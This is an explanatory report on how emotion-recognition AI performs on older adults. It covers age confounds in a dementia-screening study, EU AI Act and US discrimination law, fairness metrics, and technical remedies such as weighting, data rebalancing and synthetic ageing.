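A network trained on AffectNet gave every video frame a probability for each of seven emotions, and the researchers averaged the probabilities over the test. They classed the 256 people who scored 24 or less on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, as cognitively impaired. The impaired group's faces scored higher for sadness and anger and lower for happiness and neutrality. A classifier using these averages reached an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Using the network's internal features instead of its emotion scores raised the AUC to about 0.66.

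Software error could produce the same pattern. The impaired group was older, with an average age of 73.3 against 67.5, and that difference alone could lead a network trained on AffectNet to report more sadness and anger. The researchers tested their emotion network for differences by sex, skin tone and partly covered faces, but not by age. They did recognise that it was trained on younger and presumably healthier people, which is why they tried the internal features. One argument against error is that both groups were fairly old, and six years may not change a resting face much. The emotional differences also remained among the 408 people without signs of depression.

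In the first of two checks on age, Jiang and colleagues compared the facial features with age itself. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.669, slightly better than the facial features alone, and the two together gave 0.677. If the features held much information about cognition that age did not, combining them with age should have raised the AUC more.

A rough calculation shows how much more. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, each AUC corresponds to a distance between the two groups, which is 0.57 standard deviations for the facial features and 0.62 for age. If the two measures are unrelated, their distances combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, giving √(0.57² + 0.62²) = 0.84, or an AUC of about 0.72. The table repeats the calculation for two other measures that the researchers combined with the face.

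| Measure added to the facial features | AUC alone | Expected together, if unrelated | Reported together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the changed object | 0.729 | 0.77 | 0.766 |
| Years of education | 0.642 | 0.71 | 0.698 |
| Age | 0.669 | 0.72 | 0.677 |

Facial features added nearly as much information about cognition to viewing time and education as an unrelated measure would, but they added little to age. Much of the information they provide about cognition therefore seems to be available from age alone. The network may be reacting to wrinkles, or expressions may really change as people get older. In either case, that information wouldn't help a doctor who already knows the patient's age.

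In the second check, the researchers plotted the classifier's accuracy at different ages and found no relationship. They concluded that its classifications were independent of age, but a classifier can be equally accurate at every age and still rely on age. For example, a program could ignore the face and label everyone over 70 impaired and everyone else unimpaired. If 60% of people over 70 and 40% of younger people are impaired, the program is right 60% of the time in both groups, even though its classifications depend entirely on age.

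The paper's abstract calls the result largely independent of age, but its discussion says age may affect both cognition and expression. The evidence that the result is independent of education and eye movements is much stronger. A fairer test would compare cognitively impaired and unimpaired people of the same age, preferably using expression labels that the network did not produce.

Another worry was that impaired people looked sadder because they had just struggled through memory tests. Some participants returned for a second or third session without taking those tests first. The classifier's AUC on these sessions was 0.526, similar to the 0.540 it reached on the same number of first sessions. But both figures are close to chance, so this check had little power to find a difference.

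In a newer study, *AI-Assisted Analysis of Spontaneous Affective Facial Responses for Cognitive Status Assessment*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found the reverse pattern. They showed emotional videos to 60 people in Taiwan aged 50 to 75: 20 with healthy cognition, 20 with mild cognitive impairment and 20 with dementia. During a cheerful 14-second clip, the software detected a positive expression in 13 of the healthy group, four of those with mild impairment and none of those with dementia, all of whom it classed as neutral. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found less neutrality with impairment. Both findings could be right, since Yang and Lai's study used videos chosen to evoke emotion and Jiang's used ordinary pictures.

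Yang and colleagues handled age better in some respects. They recorded each person's resting face for five seconds and looked for departures from it, which should remove much of the effect of permanent creases. After adjustment for age and education, the groups still differed in how long they took to show an expression. However, the program discarded any frame with a confidence score below 60%. If its scores were lower for older or less mobile faces, it would have counted real but faint expressions as no response. The healthy group was also about eight years younger than the other two, and the comparison of which expressions appeared did not adjust for that.

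Yang and colleagues stress that their measures are not diagnostic, and they did not test their cut-offs on new people. Even if the cut-offs worked equally well on new people, they would raise many false alarms in general screening. The best cut-off for the 14-second clip correctly identified all the people with dementia and 75% of the healthy people. Among 1,000 older people, 80 of whom have dementia (roughly the rate in Taiwan), it would flag all 80 and another 230 who do not have it, so about three-quarters of the people flagged would be worried needlessly.

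Other studies report higher accuracy, but often on selected groups of people. *AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia* describes a study that used facial and speech data to distinguish mild cognitive impairment from dementia. Its accuracy was 76%, rising to 88% when it excluded people with depression or anxiety. Both conditions are common in the clinics that would use such a test.

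Screening for depression is at a similar stage. Jiang and colleagues adapted their system from one they had built to track patients' recovery from depression. If such a tool treated a sad face as a symptom, it could flag calm older people whose faces it misread as sad. It could also mistake Parkinson's disease for depression if it treated a blank face as a symptom.

### Drivers, callers and job applicants

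Driver monitoring is widely used. European Union vehicle rules have required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024 and distraction warnings since July 2026. Some systems infer drowsiness from steering, while others use a camera to watch the eyes. With a camera system, drivers whose upper eyelids droop with age might be wrongly classified as drowsy, and could get so many false warnings that they switch the system off or ignore it. This is an inference from how eyelids age, but it would be simple to test by comparing false warnings among alert drivers of different ages.

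Call centres use software that listens for customers' emotions. The European Commission mentions systems that detect anger to decide when to pass a caller to a human. An older caller's soft, slow voice may sound less angry than the caller is, so the system could keep them talking to a machine for longer. In one documented case of harm to customers, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints in 2022 for analysing customers' emotions in recorded calls without a proper legal basis. The case concerned privacy rather than age, and the authority did not need to show that the software had misread anyone.

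HireVue, an American video-interview company and the best-known vendor of these systems in hiring, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Such a tool might score a calm 62-year-old as irritable because of frown lines, and the employer might never learn the reason. Documented age discrimination by hiring software has involved simpler methods than emotion recognition. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit alleging that its software used dates of birth to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

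Employers have also looked at emotion software as a way to support older workers. Gunes and Churamani took part in WorkingAge, an EU-funded project to help people over 45 stay healthy in offices, factories and telework. Its tool was meant to estimate workers' physical and mental state, including their facial expressions, and recommend healthier habits. Such a tool might now be illegal in Europe, even if it is meant to help workers.

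### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act became law in 2024. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data here means personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face, voice or pulse. A system can meet this definition even if it cannot tell who the person is.

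The definition leaves out some uses that researchers would call affective computing. It does not cover a companion device that judges mood only from the words in a transcript, because words alone are not biometric data, or one that merely notes that someone is smiling. The law treats pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions, so the European Commission excludes a camera that detects drowsy drivers. The same reasoning excludes an app that only detects pain.

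| Purpose of the system | Position under the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the emotions of staff or job applicants | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring the emotions of residents, patients, customers or watch wearers | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting pain from the face | Not emotion recognition, but high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
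| Detecting drowsy drivers | Not emotion recognition | – |

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) covers systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban is narrower than the definition in Article 3(39), since a system must meet several conditions at once. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment and probation, so a European employer cannot use emotion scores from video interviews. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and courts will decide how the ban applies.

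According to the European Commission's *Recital 44*, the medical and safety exception is meant for purposes such as therapy. The Commission reads it narrowly, so general monitoring of employees' stress does not qualify. WorkingAge's tool would probably be banned if it inferred workers' emotions to improve their wellbeing, unless its makers could show a specific medical or safety need.

The ban does not protect care home residents, because the home is not their workplace. A camera could legally read residents' faces but not a nurse's, so the operator would have to make sure the system ignored staff. Recital 44 gives the imbalance of power at work and in education as a reason for the ban. A resident who depends on staff for washing and meals is in at least as weak a position, but the law classes emotion recognition on residents as high-risk and permits it with conditions.

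A system that sorted people by cognitive status would probably be high-risk even if it produced no emotion score, like the better version of Jiang and colleagues' classifier. The Commission gives a similar example of software that assigns patients to stages of disease from the way they walk, which it treats as biometric categorisation, another high-risk use. In *Public Consultation of the European Commission on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), the consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband argued that companion chatbots that infer emotions from biometric data should also be classed as high-risk.

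### What the Act requires, and when

For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the people on whom the system is meant to be used. A company selling a mood monitor for care homes could hardly meet these requirements with pictures of people in their twenties, or with mislabelled pictures of older people. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights and take steps to correct them.

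But the Act gives no minimum number of older people. Technical standards are supposed to turn its general terms into procedures companies can follow, but they are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. A developer therefore has little official guidance on what counts as "sufficiently representative" for people over 80.

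That delay is one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for emotion recognition now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market are generally exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company could therefore keep selling an emotion monitor trained on an old dataset well into the 2030s if it made no significant design changes.

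The amendment also lets more companies, including those that use a system they did not build, process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This category includes health data but never included age, so the law did not stop developers from recording age. A care provider that met the safeguards could now have a legal basis for using health data to check whether a monitor misreads residents with Parkinson's disease more often.

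Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has also required anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform people no later than when they are first exposed to it, with an exception for some law-enforcement uses. In a care home, this would include visitors. The notice offers little protection to a resident who forgets it within minutes, and a relative or legal representative would have to object on the resident's behalf.

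Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would probably cover a companion robot that detected an 85-year-old's loneliness and used it to pressure them into ruinous purchases. It would not cover a robot that only misread older faces, even repeatedly, because the ban concerns exploitation, not inaccuracy.

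### American law and the WHO's advice

The United States has no federal law specifically on emotion recognition, so an older person would usually have to rely on discrimination law. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 forbids employers with at least 20 employees from treating workers or applicants aged 40 or over worse because of their age. In 2005, the Supreme Court held that the act can also cover policies that unintentionally harm older workers, which lawyers call disparate impact. An interview program that marked down older faces would fit that description, but the employer could defend the program by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

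Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Act covers everyone aged 40 and over, and treating them as one group can hide the problem, because a program might read 45-year-olds well and 65-year-olds badly. The appeals court in Philadelphia allows claims based on a subgroup, such as workers over 50, but others have refused. In 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, which leaves more of it to private lawsuits. Some states go further than federal law, including Illinois, which requires employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews.

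The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals and nursing homes, and has no minimum age. Like the employment law, it allows decisions based on reasonable factors other than age, so a patient whose pain the software missed would have to show more than a wrong score. A person with Parkinson's disease might have a stronger claim under disability law, because the disease causes the stiff face that the software misreads.

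The World Health Organization's 2022 policy brief *Ageism in artificial intelligence for health* has no legal force but addresses the problem more directly than these laws. Stypińska and Franke describe its central demand as identifying and removing ageism in these technologies. The brief calls on developers to collect data that include older people, design systems with them and have people of different ages on their teams. It also asks that older people be able to consent to a system and contest its results. Someone with advanced dementia can seldom do either, so a carer or relative who knows them would need access to the score and a way to correct it.

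## What would make these systems fair to older adults, and do the remedies work?

European law will soon require "sufficiently representative" data for emotion recognition but sets no numerical threshold, so developers must decide for themselves what counts as fair to older adults. The natural standard is that a system should work as well for them as for everyone else. Equal performance can be defined in several ways, though, and a system can satisfy one definition while failing another.

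### Equal in what respect?

Suppose a company tests a distress monitor with 1,000 checks on younger people and 1,000 on older people. In each group, the person is in distress during 100 of the checks.

| Result | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of distress caught, out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms, out of 900 calm checks | 90 | 180 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 78% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80 / 170 = 47% | 60 / 240 = 25% |

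Equal accuracy would require the monitor to be right equally often in both groups. Equal error rates would require it to miss distress equally often in both groups, and to raise false alarms equally often for calm people in both. This monitor misses 20% of younger people's distress and 40% of older people's, and its false-alarm rate is 10% for younger people and 20% for older people. Equal reliability of alarms would require the same share of alarms to be correct in both groups. A nurse who answers an older person's alarm will find nothing wrong three times out of four.

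Accuracy is the least informative of these measures when distress is rare, because a monitor could miss almost all of it and still be right most of the time.

The measure that matters most depends on how a reading is used. Missed cases are the main danger when an alarm is the only way someone gets help, as with pain in a person who cannot speak. Reliability matters most when every alarm takes staff time, because people stop answering alarms that are usually wrong. The false-alarm rate matters most when readings build up in a care record, because a doctor might mistake a run of false "sad" entries for depression. If staff see a confidence value beside each reading, readings marked 90% should also be right equally often at 30 and at 85, which was not true of the RAF-DB models that Wang tested. For a robot that only chooses between two greetings, equal accuracy across ages is probably enough.

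A developer usually cannot satisfy all of these at once. Suppose an improved monitor catches 80% of distress and raises false alarms in 10% of calm checks, whatever the person's age. If older people are in distress in 300 of every 1,000 checks and younger people in 100, the monitor raises 240 correct alarms and 70 false ones for older people. That makes 77% of their alarms correct, compared with 47% for younger people. When error rates are equal, alarms are more reliable in the group where distress is more common. Changing the alarm threshold for one group could make the alarms equally reliable, but the error rates would then differ.

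The gap between age groups can also close because the system gets worse for younger people, which helps nobody. Studies of remedies therefore need to report each group's score as well as the gap.

### Giving scarce faces more weight

Training reduces the average error over all the pictures, so a group that supplies few of them has little influence. The simplest remedy is to make each of its pictures count for more. Gaya-Morey and colleagues, whose three networks did worse on people over 60, multiplied each training picture's error by a weight:

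w(s, a) = N_min / N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of training pictures that show expression s in age group a, and N_min is the number in the smallest combination of expression and age group. If the smallest combination were 250 pictures of disgusted older people, each would have a weight of 1. If there were 50,000 pictures of happy younger adults, each would have a weight of 250 / 50,000 = 0.005. Both combinations would then have a total weight of 250.

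Every combination of age group and expression has the same total weight, so each expression counts equally within each age group. A network then can't reduce its error by treating old age as a sign of sadness, even if the training pictures of older people are labelled sad unusually often. The drawback is that each scarce picture in the example counts 200 times as much as a picture of a happy adult, so any mistake in its label also counts 200 times as much.

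The baseline networks already gave rare expressions extra weight, so age was the only new factor. The researchers had only software estimates of people's ages, but their results suggest that rough estimates are good enough for this purpose.

### Telling the network about age

The same team tried two further methods, both added to the weighting. In one, the network predicts age alongside emotion. It extracts a list of features from a face and passes them to two final layers, one that chooses the expression and one that estimates age in years. Training reduces a weighted sum of the two errors, so the features have to retain information about age. In use, the system ignores the age estimate, and nobody needs to supply the person's age.

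In the other method, the network compresses its features into a shorter list, adds the person's age as one more number, and passes everything to the layer that chooses the expression. This requires each person's age, which a care home has on record but a shop with a camera does not. Age alone also gives little information about a face, since two 80-year-olds can have very different skin.

Both methods let the system interpret the same crease differently at different ages. In the earlier example of a crease between the brows, no single cut-off suited everyone, but software given people's ages could use a cut-off of 3 for younger people and 5 for older people and classify every face correctly. Other researchers have instead removed age from the features. Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that this suits hiring or insurance, where age should make no difference, but not tasks where the system has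 to compensate for age.

The table shows each network's macro-averaged F1 score for people aged 60 or over, with the gap from the score for adults aged 18 to 59 in brackets.

| Network | No age correction | Weighting | Weighting and predicting age | Weighting and age as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.733 (0.098) | 0.762 (0.042) | 0.780 (0.030) | 0.786 (0.025) |
| Swin Transformer | 0.754 (0.073) | 0.804 (0.037) | 0.751 (0.085) | 0.782 (0.040) |
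| ConvNeXt | 0.753 (0.092) | 0.814 (0.038) | 0.794 (0.047) | 0.798 (0.048) |

Weighting alone cut ConvNeXt's gap from 0.092 to 0.038. Older people's score rose by 0.061, and younger adults' score rose by 0.008. Swin Transformer also improved for both groups. The gap alone can mislead, though, as it does for MobileNetV3, the smallest network. Its gap shrank by 0.056, but almost half of that came from a drop in the younger adults' score, from 0.831 to 0.804. A small network may have less capacity to learn both groups' faces.

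No method was best for every network. Predicting age did not improve Swin Transformer's score on older people, which also varied widely over the five training runs. Most differences between the three methods are no more than about twice the usual variation between runs, so they are weak grounds for preferring one method. Weighting is the obvious method to try first because it needs no change to the network.

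Nearly all the improvement came from neutral faces, which the corrected networks less often mistook for angry or sad, and from sad faces, which they less often mistook for disgusted. With ConvNeXt and weighting, scores for older people's fear, disgust and anger fell slightly. A care home using such a network would get fewer false alarms about calm residents but might miss fear slightly more often.

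The improvement on neutral faces also suggests that annotators labelling calm older people as sad is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. Weighting gives more influence to AffectNet's existing pictures of older people, including their labels. If most of the labels on calm older faces had been wrong, weighting should have led the model to mistake calm older people for sad more often, but it did so less often.

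Nobody has shown that the gains carry over from the posed photographs in FACES to an 85-year-old watching television.

### Changing the mix of pictures

A developer can choose training pictures that are more evenly spread across age groups instead of weighting scarce ones. Gao and colleagues trained the same network on two selections from AffectNet. One had 15,000 pictures in the original age proportions, including about 900 of people aged 65 to 84 and 45 of people aged 85 or over. The other had 3,000 pictures from each of the four younger age groups and all 973 available pictures of the oldest group.

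With the even selection, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.0% for people aged 65 to 84 and from 64.9% to 69.3% for the oldest-old. It fell by about a point or less for the three youngest groups. Results for the oldest-old also became much more stable, with the standard deviation over five test rounds falling from 14 points to 2.5. The researchers attribute this to better learning.

A simpler explanation is that the test set got bigger. When 45 pictures were split over five rounds, each round tested the network on about nine pictures of the oldest people, and chance would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with about 3 points when there were 973 pictures, or about 195 per round. The 4.4-point gain for the oldest people is just as uncertain, since the first figure depends on only 45 pictures. The 1.5-point gain for people aged 65 to 84 is about as large as the sampling error.

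More than tripling the number of older faces therefore had little measurable effect within AffectNet. This fits Poyiadzi and colleagues' experiment, in which leaving out the oldest faces did little harm. Gains were much larger when researchers tested on FACES. One possible reason is that AffectNet's training and test pictures may share labelling errors.

### Separate models for separate ages

A more ambitious remedy gives each age group its own model, or its own part of one. In *Facial Expression Recognition with Age-Group Expression Feature Learning*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a network with a branch for each age group and a shared part that learns from all of them. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each piece of information, keeps the features of well-represented groups from dominating. They report gains for disadvantaged age groups without losses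 for the others.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues report that, on older faces in FACES, Huang's method raised the accuracy of a network trained on RAF-DB from 57.9% to 67.8%. Their own networks, trained on AffectNet, had F1 scores of 0.733 to 0.754 on the same faces before any correction for age. Accuracy and F1 are only loosely comparable, but Wang also found that models trained on AffectNet were much more accurate on older faces than those trained on RAF-DB. The choice of training data can therefore matter more than a design made for older people.

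A model can also specialise in older people. *Transfer Learning Through Adaptive Fine-Tuning and Attention Mechanism Framework* (2025) describes a MobileNet pretrained on everyday photographs, then adjusted to recognise six expressions on older faces. The researchers added a component that learns which features to amplify, hoping it would favour the marks of expression over wrinkles. Accuracy on FACES reached 95.5%, but the training and test pictures came from the same studio. FACES has 12 photographs of each person, so the figure would be too high if anyone appeared in both training and testing. Wang made sure nobody appeared in both, retrained only the final layer, and got 83% to 94% on older faces.

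In Wang's experiment, training layers on older people also reduced accuracy on young faces in at least four of the five models, so part of the gap closed because young faces did worse. The layers trained on older people scored at most 4.1 points higher on young faces than on older ones. For NLA, the smallest model, that means at most 87.3% on young faces, compared with 94.2% for a layer trained on young people. Training on a half-and-half mix gave older people most of the benefit of specialised training, and it is probably a safer choice for a product that serves all ages.

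A product with several specialised models also has to choose one for each person. If it estimates age from the face, it can choose wrongly for the people the specialised model was meant to help. DeepFace usually underestimates older people's ages, so it would often send a 75-year-old to the model for middle-aged adults. Where staff can enter a date of birth, the product can use the person's actual age instead.

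### Making old faces by computer

Augmentation means altering training pictures to add variety, for instance by flipping, rotating or blurring them. Gao and colleagues applied mild changes to pictures of people under 65 and stronger ones to pictures of older people, including small distortions meant to imitate differences in facial muscles. They report large improvements, with accuracy on sad faces of all ages rising from almost nothing to 65%.

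The comparison can't show that augmentation caused the improvement, because the training data changed along with the method. The baseline network trained on RAF-DB, while the improved one trained on an age-balanced selection from AffectNet and ExpW. The baseline's test included very few faces of people over 64, all of them happy or sad. The age-balanced selection was meant to have 500 pictures for each combination of age and emotion, but by the researchers' count AffectNet has only 973 pictures of people aged 85 or over across all seven emotions.

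Augmentation also has a limit that better experiments would not remove. Rotating a photograph of one 88-year-old produces more photographs of the same person, and the network cannot learn from them how other 88-year-olds smile.

Synthetic ageing gets around this by making young faces look old. Developers use software to add wrinkles and sagging to a labelled picture of a young person, and they keep the original label. A calm 25-year-old can be made to look 75 and still be labelled "neutral", because annotators never saw the wrinkles they might have mistaken for sadness. Training on such pictures can teach the network to discount frown lines. *Improved Deep Convolutional Neural Network with Age Augmentation for Facial Emotion Recognition*, a study for companion robots, reports that this raised accuracy and made results more even across age groups, including seniors.

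Artificially aged faces still move like young ones. In Grondhuis and colleagues' experiment, students read artificially aged faces almost as well as young faces but read real old faces noticeably worse, so the software had left out something that makes real old faces hard to read. A system trained on synthetic old faces could do well on a synthetic test and still struggle with real people. Its developer would need to test it on real older faces, whatever pictures it was trained on.

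The reverse approach is to smooth the wrinkles out of an older person's picture before the system analyzes it. Grondhuis and colleagues' results are discouraging here too, since students read older faces less accurately after software had made the faces look young.

### What better recordings would take

All of these methods reuse existing data. New recordings of older people could add what is missing, and there are precedents for this. Park and colleagues note that companies whose software often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women retrained it on more balanced data and cut the error rate nearly tenfold on a similar test. A speech model also did much better on older English speakers after training on both older and younger voices.

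Adapting a system may need surprisingly few people. Wang retrained each final layer on 36 people, who appear in 432 FACES photographs. Testing needs many more. To measure a detection rate of about 80% to within five percentage points either way, a tester needs roughly 250 cases of distress. If distress occurs in one check in ten, that takes about 2,500 checks. Park and colleagues divide older adults into those aged 65 to 74, 75 to 84, and 85 or over. Separate results for all three bands would take about 7,500 checks, and more if the same people appear repeatedly, because ten recordings of one person provide less information than recordings of ten people. A care product would also need separate results for people with dementia and people with Parkinson's disease.

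Researchers can compare a system's results across age groups only if people's ages are recorded. Park and colleagues found that, of the 24 face datasets that documented age, only about a fifth gave exact ages or birth years. Others gave an overall range, used bands of uneven width, or used only the labels "young" and "old". In some, annotators had guessed the ages from the pictures. Park and colleagues call for a standard procedure for documenting age. Emotion datasets would also benefit from stating how their makers chose the labels.

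Test reports should also describe how the images were prepared. When Wang left a wider margin around each face, accuracy on young faces fell by 26 to 44 points for the three RAF-DB models, far more than the effect of age. Two of the models no longer recognised any happy faces. A developer who framed older people's faces slightly differently from young people's could create an age gap or hide one.

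Older people can also help decide what to record. Researchers who chose film clips for students found that the clips often provoked a different emotion in older viewers, which a few conversations beforehand might have revealed. *Improved Deep Convolutional Neural Network with Age Augmentation for Facial Emotion Recognition* lists older people's privacy concerns among the reasons their data are hard to collect. Letting participants watch their recordings, delete them, and limit who may use them would give them some say over uses they dislike and would probably make recruitment easier.

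Dementia makes consent harder to obtain. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows research with people who cannot consent only if it concerns the condition impairing them, or treatment for that condition, and would not work as well with only people who can consent. Researchers must also consult someone who knows the person, and stop involving the person if they seem to object. A project on recognising pain in dementia would probably qualify, but one on improving a robot's small talk probably would not. Researchers can ask for consent early in the illness, but people who agree then may not want to be filmed years later.

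Recording real distress is also a problem, because nobody should frighten or hurt a frail person to collect data. One answer is to film care that would happen anyway. Asgarian and colleagues used pictures from an examination in which a physiotherapist looked for painful areas. This takes more time than photographing students, but adding labels to existing recordings, as Jeong and colleagues did with the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease, takes much less work. Sharing only measurements, such as the positions of points on the face, protects privacy better than sharing video. But the programs that place those points are less accurate for people with dementia, so their errors would become part of the data.

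### Is a smaller gap the right aim?

Some psychologists would object to the whole effort. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on six emotions in adults from different cultures, infants, children, and people born blind. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they did not make the expected face consistently enough when they had the emotion, or rarely enough when they didn't, for anyone to diagnose a feeling from a face. The review has no separate section on old age, but there is little reason to think that the link between faces and feelings is stronger in older adults.

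On average, people scowl in about 25% of the moments when they are angry, according to Barrett in *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS). They also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 checks and scowls in 25 of those, and also scowls in 45 (5%) of the other 900. A program that flagged every scowl, and nothing else, as anger would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments, and only 25 of its 70 alarms (36%) would be right. If these results were the same at every age, the program would pass fairness tests that compare age groups but still detect anger poorly.

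The objection also applies to the evidence for the remedies, because FACES consists of posed expressions, which tend to be stereotyped. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors photographed while responding to detailed scenarios rather than a single emotion word used many different faces for the same emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had a moderately consistent look, and viewers' judgements changed when they learned the scenario. When weighting closes part of the gap on FACES, the networks have become better at recognising older people's standard poses, but it is unknown whether they have become better at recognising older people's feelings.

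The objection also concerns surveillance. Monitors that work well on older people are easier to sell to care homes, so a smaller gap could bring more cameras into the bedrooms of people who cannot refuse them. The data can also spread to other uses. All five networks that Wang tested were first trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face pictures from the web. Microsoft took it down in 2019, after critics pointed out that the people in it had never agreed to be there, but the models trained on it remain in use. Models trained on care-home residents' faces could likewise stay in use after the collection was withdrawn.

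### Replies to the objection

One remedy is for systems to claim less about what people feel. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, separate what expressions people produce, how accurately others infer the feelings behind them, and how others respond to a face's appearance, whatever the person feels. Researchers often run these three questions together. A system could report only appearance, such as "brows lowered" instead of "angry", and leave a nurse who knows the resident to work out why.

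The age gap still matters. Trained coders can check whether someone has lowered their brows, and permanent frown lines can lead software to get this wrong. Even people who strongly doubt that faces reveal feelings therefore have a reason to want accurate detection on older faces. But software that claims only to detect facial movements can still be used intrusively, for example to make people smile on demand. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) recounts that in 2020 a Canon subsidiary in Beijing fitted its office doors to open when someone grinned.

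In a second reply, published in the same journal as Barrett's review, the emotion researchers Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner disputed how weak the link between facial expressions and emotions is. They wrote that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even if they do not match six emotions one to one. They proposed measuring voice, head and body movements alongside the face, according to APS. That might suit older people especially well, given the finding that older women showed sadness mainly by lowering their heads. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* also supports the view that facial expressions are meaningful, with a much larger study in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 videos and reported their feelings. For each video, the viewers' combined facial expressions predicted their average feelings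 very accurately.

That result is about groups, and the study also found that individuals differed a lot. Averaging over many viewers cancels out individual habits, such as smiling when nervous or hardly moving. A bedroom monitor records only one person, and collecting more recordings of a resident who hardly moves does not cancel out that habit. The finding is therefore much less useful to a nurse caring for one resident than to a company that wants to know whether an audience enjoyed a film.

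Clinical benefit is a stronger answer, because a medical test does not need a correct theory of emotion. If a "sadness" score identified people who later turned out to have depression, doctors could use it even if those people did not feel sad at the time. The score would have to agree with a diagnosis, a pain scale or some other outcome that does not come from the face. So far the evidence is mixed. Jiang and colleagues report that facial emotions distinguished people with cognitive impairment from others largely independently of age, but in their figures, combining facial emotions with age did only slightly better than using age alone. PainChek's good results depend heavily on a carer's answers to questions.

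The last reply is that leaving older people out of the data can also harm them. Companies have trained systems mostly on young people, and anyone can use one on an 85-year-old. Without recordings of older people, nobody can measure how often such a system is wrong about them, so a relative who wants it removed has no figures to show. Relying on human judgment instead is imperfect too, since people misread many older faces, and a busy carer may not be looking when a resident who cannot speak is in pain.

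This argument is strongest when the system is already in use, or when it detects something staff can verify, such as a grimace during a transfer from bed to chair. It is much weaker when someone could decline to install the system. If a product claims to know how a resident feels, a care home helps the resident more by refusing it than a developer does by training it on a thousand more older adults' faces.
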